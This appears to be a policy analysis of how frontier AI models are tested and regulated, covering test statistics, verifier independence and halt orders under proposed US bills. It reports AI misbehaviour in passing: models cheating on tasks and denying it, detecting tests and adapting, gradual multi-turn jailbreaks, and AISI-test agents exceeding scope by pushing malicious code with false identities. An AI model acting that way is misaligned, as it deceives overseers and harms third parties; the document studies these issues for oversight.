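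Interpreting a test result requires knowing the targets as well as the score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of a later OpenAI model, reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

In a safeguard test, the protections stay on and the tester tries to get past them. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined large-scale automated testing with human red teaming, in which people act as attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests whether malicious instructions hidden in other material can take over a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports attack success rates from 2.3 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These results apply to the product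 as tested, not to published weights that users have altered.

A conduct test gives a model a task and checks whether it follows the rules when nobody is attacking it. AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Gray Swan's tests found much larger differences between models. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) reports cheating rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

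A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. It might be able to help design a pathogen but refuse almost every request to do so, or it might resist attackers and still cheat on ordinary work. A law that requires "testing" without specifying the kind could let the developer choose the one its model is most likely to pass.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and the safeguards hold every time. If each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

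(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. For 300 trials, the upper bound is 1 per cent. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that.

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures, provided the uses are of the kind tested. If the trials were requests for help with a weapon, the calculation applies only to a million such requests.

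| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. That row matters for expensive tests such as AISI's network attack. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, AISI could have ruled out only success rates above 26 per cent, and a real attacker can try more than ten times.

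Success on a capability test proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the harness was poor or that the evaluator stopped too early. Someone with better tools may succeed with the same model a few months later.

Test results that show no misbehaviour are the hardest to interpret. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot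 determine whether they have, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Why real use breaks the assumption of independence

In real use, failures are rarely independent. A person who finds a way past a safeguard can share it with thousands of others. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a weakness in one copy is present in all of them. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately and keep changing them until something works, so a failure rate from a tester's list of prompts may be a poor guide to how likely they are to succeed.

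Long conversations cause a similar problem, because each answer depends on what came before. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November criticising tests that use a single prompt. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

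Trials within a test can depend on each other too. Gray Swan's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent comes from 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 attempts would be 4 per cent, so the company must have run the scenarios repeatedly or scored them in some finer way. Running a scenario again gives less information than trying a new one. Survey statisticians correct for this by counting n trials, in groups of m with a correlation of r within each group, as about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If the 300 clean trials consisted of 30 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and r was 0.5, they would count as only about 55 independent trials. The upper bound would rise from 1 per cent to roughly 5.5 per cent, or 55,000 failures in a million uses.

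### When a test causes harm

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one and ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that several cases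 came close to causing harm.

A clean record can also mean little when a model has had few runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth. The five models with no recorded violations had only 44 runs between them. Even if all five had the same underlying rate, the upper bound on that rate would be nearly 7 per cent, and for a single model with nine runs it would be about 28 per cent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

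AISI is cautious about why the agents broke the intended limits. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within those limits, but agents also broke them when the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported incidents of their own before the AISI report, which Willison (2026) introduced with the words "It happened again." Some cyber tests in 2026 reached real companies, so a law that requires more testing also needs safety rules for the tests. The changes AISI is making to its own tests would be a reasonable start. It will require a justification for internet access, monitor tests as they run, check that the intended solution works, and limit in advance what an agent can do if it ignores its instructions.

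The FRONTIER Act barely addresses accidents during external tests. It directs the regulator to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include rules on containment, but it does not mention containment itself. A developer would have to report a loss of control of its model, but a verifier would have no similar duty to report an accident in its own test. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, which on a plain reading would include one that began during the verifier's test.

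### Whether the science is too immature for law

Critics can make a strong case that governments should not attach legal consequences to such tests yet. METR's estimates for Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it treated cheating. Good tests also become outdated quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. Astra came close to the top of the scale, so the researchers could only place its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. If Congress had based a legal threshold on that forecast, the threshold would have been out of date within months.

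A fixed pass mark could become obsolete, and it could also do harm. Developers would have a reason to train for the required test, and a pass could reassure the public about dangers the test didn't cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks.

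Supporters of legislation can reply that a law doesn't need to set a pass mark. It can require developers to give evaluators access, evaluators to report their methods and findings, and both to update their methods as models change. These duties would help the science mature, because outside researchers need to examine systems to improve the tests for them. The Carnegie report similarly defends California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policies.

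The FRONTIER Act follows this approach in part. Applicants for a verifier's licence must explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and the regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report. The bill doesn't name a benchmark or a score.

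The reply works well for access and reporting. It is less convincing for laws that make release depend on proof of safety, as the MONITOR Act and Jayapal's charters would, because a regulator would have to decide when a clean result was good enough. Evidence of danger can support legal action much sooner than evidence of safety can. If a model completes a network attack in three of ten attempts, officials know it has the ability, even if they can't estimate its success rate precisely, but they know much less if it fails every attempt.

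### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Although the FRONTIER Act sets no test score, it does set a standard. Verifiers must judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In mathematical terms, the expected benefit B must exceed the sum of each possible catastrophe's probability multiplied by its loss:

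B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year. If the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model meets the standard as long as the yearly probability is below 2 per cent. But if each catastrophe cost just over $1 billion, the smallest property loss the bill counts, the benefits would outweigh 19 of them a year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended the standard to allow so many.

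No current test could measure either side of the inequality. The probability that someone uses a model to attack critical infrastructure, for example, depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards, how much the model helps them and whether the attack then succeeds. Safeguard tests address how often attackers get through, and capability tests give some idea of how much the model would help. If 1,000 people made a serious attempt each year and 1 per cent got past the safeguards, ten would obtain the model's help. If each of those ten had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number would be one a year, but if the chance were one in 10,000, it would be one every thousand years. A verifier cannot determine from tests of the model which of these is closer to the truth.

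The benefits are no easier to estimate. A developer's forecast would depend on sales, scientific discoveries and uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a team of security specialists would be poorly qualified to check it. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can observe both in the same patients during clinical trials. Even a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody suffers a particular side effect rules out only rates above about one in a thousand.

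The wording is also a problem because it refers to all of the model's benefits, not just its additional benefits over the model people already use. The developer of a slightly better successor could therefore cite the whole value of AI assistance to justify a much larger risk. The standard also becomes looser as a model becomes more valuable. If the benefits already outweighed the risk, the developer could leave out a $10 million safeguard that would reduce expected losses by $500 million.

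A standard of this kind allows for some risk, since no useful model is free of it, and leaves room for judgement where measurement is impossible. Under the bill, however, private verifiers would make much of that judgement, and they could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out not to meet the standard. Congress could instead ask them for things they can check, such as whether a model has a listed dangerous capability, how often its safeguards fail under a described attack and whether the developer's monitoring catches agents that break the rules. A public official could then weigh the benefits against the remaining risk, and would have to publish the assumptions behind that decision.

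## Who does the testing, who pays, and what keeps them independent

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay the people who judge its safeguards, as companies do with their financial auditors. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, instead wants a government agency to test the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The table compares the four arrangements as American politicians and companies now propose them.

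| Arrangement | Who appoints the tester | Who pays | What the tester sees | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer (FRONTIER Act) | Developer | Developer | Records, staff and systems needed to check that the developer followed its framework | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Licensed independent verification organisation (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from a list of licence holders | Developer | Records, staff and systems needed to judge the safeguards, including for internal use | Commerce Department and developer at the same time |
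| Government agency (Gottheimer's bill) | Congress, by naming the agency | Taxpayers | The model before release, with information on training, safety tests and release plans | The agency, which sends recommendations to the developer |
| Embedded evaluator (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Developer | Set by private agreement | Continuing access close to that of staff | Set by private agreement |

### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

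The July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets rules for the yearly compliance audit of large developers. The auditor must explain any material departure from the developer's safety framework, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment or its amount conditional on the results.

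The auditor has a right to unredacted records, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. These restrictions may be sensible for material that a foreign spy would want. They also make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding that the developer later disputes.

The bill is inconsistent about whether the government receives the unredacted audit report. Its section on audits gives officials only the redacted report, even on request, but its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

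A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would set its own timetable but have to report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the developer to pass on bad news. Officials could also demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

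The ban on pay tied to results applies only to compliance auditors. Verifiers' judgement matters more, but the bill leaves their pay to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. Those rules would probably include a similar ban, but Congress could easily put one in the bill itself.

### How a verifier can lose its licence

An organisation that wants a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors, and report where its money comes from. METR, for example, would have to disclose the computing credits it receives from developers, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether the credits compromise its independence.

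The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the organisation has verified turn out not to meet the bill's standard for managing catastrophic risk. The organisation can keep its licence if it proves that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

The exception also encourages verifiers to protect themselves by listing every fault they can think of. A report with 200 recommendations won't help officials find the five that matter. The regulator could reduce this problem by making verifiers rank their recommendations by urgency.

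Losing the licence is almost the only penalty a verifier would face, because the bill shields it from most lawsuits and sets no fines for it. Officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty when there are few verifiers. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002 left large American companies with four big accounting firms instead of five. If Commerce had licensed only two verifiers for frontier AI, revoking one licence would leave one organisation to assess all the very large developers. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to use.

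### State bills and Anthropic's draft

Illinois's SB 315 will require only a compliance audit, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year while running serious risks. California's SB 53 requires no outside audit, and the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote concludes that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would as introduced let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble these bodies and could lose approval on several of the same grounds, but the federal bill gives the legal protection to the verifier instead of the developer. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors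 to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would help the state keep track of auditors, but it wouldn't change who hires or pays them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This is weaker than Anthropic's June framework, which proposed public or pooled funding.

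Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent listed risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier identifies the danger. The difference could matter if an evaluator found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

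### Government review

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but can't replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he said this on 17 November, a week after introducing the American AI Security Act with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. His point about clearances is strong for some risks. For example, a tester may need classified knowledge that few private organisations can see to judge whether a model's advice on a radiological weapon would work.

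The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to a covered model before the model is released or substantially modified. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

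President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary version of such a review. It also told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Rep. Josh Gottheimer welcomed the order as a first step but said it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

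A government agency doesn't lose a client when it reports bad results, but other interests could affect its judgment. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks, so a model that is unusually good at hacking could be useful to it as well as dangerous. If the tests are classified, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a lenient review reflects the evidence or the agency's wish to use the model. A president who wants faster development, or who has quarrelled with a developer, may also pressure the agency.

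CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no intelligence mission, but its legal basis is weak. Congress had never formally authorised it when FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have established the centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would still rely on voluntary agreements with developers for evaluations.

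### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to monitor its safety practices. He said Anthropic would do this without waiting for its rivals and would give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to an AP report carried in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

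An evaluator who is in the building every week can notice things a periodic review would miss, such as staff overriding a safety alert to meet a launch date. Continuing access also helps evaluators assess the risks of internal use, because they can watch how the company supervises its AI agents long before it releases a model.

The AP account describes the access but doesn't give the terms for pay, publication or dismissal, which will largely determine what the public gains from the arrangement. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A similar condition for embedded evaluators would let the company control what outsiders learn. Both commitments are voluntary, so a company could also withdraw access just when its evaluators had found something serious.

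Working alongside a company's staff can weaken an evaluator's judgement. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. One person he interviewed for his 2009 report claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but it would remove them just as they had learned how the company works. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators employed by the government inside the companies, which would find it harder to send them away.

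### Payment by the company under examination

Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support outside auditing. But supporters may still disagree about how strict auditors should be, and the way auditors are paid affects how strict they are.

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verification model, argues for a competitive market because competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute, and the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails. This should work well if developers compete to hire the most rigorous verifier. But a developer that wants a favourable report will look for a lenient verifier, and competition will then push standards down.

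The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state already required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system.

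Under the reformed system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent technical staff repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that the true figure was 59 per cent, which implies that at least 88 per cent of the plants over the limit had been reported as within it. Auditors under the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully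 under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why appointment and retesting both matter. Suppose a verifier has N clients of equal value. If it criticises one of them, that client replaces it with probability s. If it gives a false favourable report, somebody discovers this with probability d, and the verifier loses its licence and all N clients. Honesty is then the more profitable choice when

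d × N > s

If a verifier has two clients and the chance that a criticised client leaves, s, is even, then the chance of discovery, d, has to exceed 25 per cent. If the regulator assigns the verifier for a fixed term, s falls to zero and the verifier loses no business by reporting honestly. Retesting helps by raising d. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which may keep many verifiers honest. But without retests, d could be very low, because a false report might stand for years until somebody misused the model.

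### Which safeguards the AI proposals include

| Proposal | Tester not chosen by the developer | Common or public funding | Independent retests | Consequence for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | No | No, but pay can't depend on results | No | None specific to auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | No, but Commerce decides who is eligible | No | Commerce may order them | Loss of licence |
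| SB 813, as introduced | No, but the attorney general decides who is eligible | No | No | Loss of approval |
| AB 1405 | No | No | No | Complaints to a state agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | No | No, but pay can't depend on results | None reported | None reported |
| Gottheimer's bill | Yes | Yes | No | None specific to reviewers |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the Gujarat reforms on retesting. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would be much like the Gujarat system if assessments were selected at random and done by a different verifier, but the bill requires neither. Retesting would also be harder than in Gujarat. An engineer can sample the same chimney again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Commerce could start with results that another team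 can reproduce, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards.

The bill could also provide a basis for common funding. It already requires large developers to pay the Under Secretary a fee for a public register, and Congress could add a second fee for verification. If five very large developers each paid the $6 million assumed earlier for a licensed verifier, the fund would receive $30 million a year. The regulator could then assign verifiers for terms of, say, three years, long enough for them to learn how a company works. As drafted, the bill lets a developer replace its verifier after a critical report or keep a friendly one indefinitely.

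### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make some certification decisions on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the rest. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a software system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

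The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

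The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be in a stronger position than those employees, because they would work for a separate organisation and report directly to the government. Embedded evaluators would be in a position more like that of the employees if the developer selects them, pays them and controls what they can pass on. Public employment doesn't guarantee independence either. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

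After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people large aircraft manufacturers choose for this work. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would examine the qualifications of a verifier's staff before granting a licence, but it wouldn't approve the person leading the assessment of a particular developer.

### The shortage of testers

Strict independence rules reduce an already small supply of testers, because most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work to organisations that meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entry. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* credits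 the sponsors with seeing the problem but still warns of a possible bottleneck, like the one in a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage of verifiers would mainly delay the assessments. Existing very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Commerce Department licensing the first one that has room for a client. If Congress passed the bill at the start of April 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of September, and the first licence might follow three months later. Developers could then wait until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first reports might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

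A single verifier with room for only one client would be enough to start the period in which every very large developer must hire one. The other developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier when none was available. The bill makes no exception for this, though the drafters could add one by starting the period only when verifiers have enough capacity for all of these developers.

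The number of people needed may be manageable. If five developers each needed two reports a year, and each report took ten specialists three months, the work would occupy about 25 people full time. At $1 million a year each, including overheads, they would cost $25 million, which the $30 million fund in the earlier example could cover. Continuous monitoring would require more people, and some of the specialists would need security clearances, but the workforce would still be small by the standards of other regulated industries.

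Reviewing every release would take more capacity. If five developers each released a new or substantially modified model every month, the NSA would receive 60 models a year under Gottheimer's bill. With 30-day reviews, it would have about five in progress at any time. If it had staff for only three at once, it could finish about 36 a year. Developers could release the other 24 without a completed review, because the bill lets them proceed when the government misses its deadline. Under a law that required approval, such as the MONITOR Act, those 24 models would have to wait.

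## How an order to halt a model would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out each step and most of the deadlines. Trahan's revision of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Published accounts of the revision describe no change to section 8, so the July deadlines are the only ones available.

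### The finding and the two orders

A long halt requires two orders. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a developer's work on a model, or its use of the model, presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order against substantially the same activity is in force. The final order requires a full finding, with a written statement of the facts and the main reasons.

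If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before making the full finding. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a few hours might be enough. If the risk is too urgent for even a brief delay, the Secretary can serve the order first, with written reasons for not waiting, and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to fix the problem.

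Every order must name the model, describe the dangerous activity, give a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must describe that action too.

### What an order can reach

An order can apply to development and internal use as well as release. This matters because the models that worry people most may never be released. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest internal models.

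The Secretary can order a complete shutdown of a model or halt only one purpose, one group of users or one channel of access. An order can also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the Secretary could have stopped OpenAI from testing the model with any route to the internet and allowed its other uses.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, including any the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It extends to any later model trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a developer could use the halted model's answers to train a near copy and release it under a new name.

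The rule has a gap when one model helps build the next. If a halted model had written most of the software for training its successor but supplied little of the training data, the successor would probably fall outside the order, because its developer had not trained it on the halted model's outputs in the usual sense. The Secretary could name the successor in an amended order, but only if there were grounds to find that it was dangerous too.

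An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept running the model for the developer would violate it, but a stranger who had downloaded published weights and had no dealings with the developer would not.

### The calendar

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, and the developer waits until the last permitted day to ask for a hearing.

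| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy of the order and the basis for it |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 44 | Last safe day for a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

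A provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. If the decision comes on day D, the order lapses on day

min(D + 7, 45)

If the Secretary decided on day 40, the order would lapse on day 45, because the 45-day limit would cut the seven days to five. An early decision would make the order lapse sooner. For example, if the developer asked for a hearing on day 2 and the Secretary decided on day 12, the order would lapse on day 19. The Secretary has the most time if the developer never asks for a hearing, because the Secretary could then issue a final order at any point after day 10.

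Five days should be enough for a Secretary who has prepared, since staff can draft the written statement during the hearing. A late decision is a bigger danger. The bill requires a decision within 30 days of the request but makes no provision for a hearing that overruns, which could easily happen in a dispute over a large body of technical evidence. If the decision came on day 46, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one.

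The Secretary could issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity only on the basis of materially different facts. A new incident would probably qualify. A new test that confirmed the old danger might not, because the developer could argue that it was only new evidence of the same facts. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal body, including the president, to halt a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A delay of one day could therefore leave the federal government unable to use that ground to halt a model the Secretary had just judged dangerous.

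The ban on repeat orders is useful because it stops an official from keeping a model off the market indefinitely with one provisional order after another. Congress could keep the ban but extend the provisional order when a decision is late. The order could then last until seven days after the decision, with an absolute limit of, say, 60 days.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. Keeping an order in force for a full year would take four renewals, because the original order and three renewals cover only 360 days. The developer has no right to a new hearing at renewal, but it can challenge each renewal in court. If the Secretary forgets to renew an order, the ban on repeat orders also applies.

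The Secretary must lift an order early, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the stated conditions or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

### Hearings, courts and penalties

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which let officials suspend a supplier on adequate evidence, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, a fairly low bar. A hearing officer may run the proceedings, but the Secretary, who issued the order, makes the decision.

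The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, the only court with jurisdiction. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges check whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, rather than deciding for themselves whether the model is dangerous. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

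Each violation of an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million for every day it continued. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine for a single violation and keep violating the order, but other provisions would make that unattractive. The court would have to issue an injunction once the government showed that someone had broken an order or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, would face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. A developer also couldn't ignore a final order and then argue in the penalty case that the order was invalid.

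### How other proposals would stop a model

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate in an emergency | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk on the same scale, from one of three causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Depends on the court | No limit reported |
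| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | No deadline reported | No limit reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A model judged unsafe | The federal government | Before release | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | A restriction that is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed timetable | No set limit |
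| Amodei's wait | A much more capable new model, dangerous or not | The statute itself | Automatic | 60 to 90 days, with possible extension |

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce officials could not shut a model down themselves, even after concluding that it posed an imminent risk, Business Today reports. They would have to ask the district court in Washington for an order, and the draft would bar every other federal body from suspending a model, according to CNA.

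Going to court first need not be slow, because under the ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Evidence is the harder problem. The facts will be incomplete in the first days of an emergency, and a judge with no technical staff would have to decide whether a model was about to cause mass deaths. Under section 8, by contrast, a judge would review the Secretary's decision weeks later, with a full record. The draft protects developers better against a bad order but makes a justified one more likely to fail.

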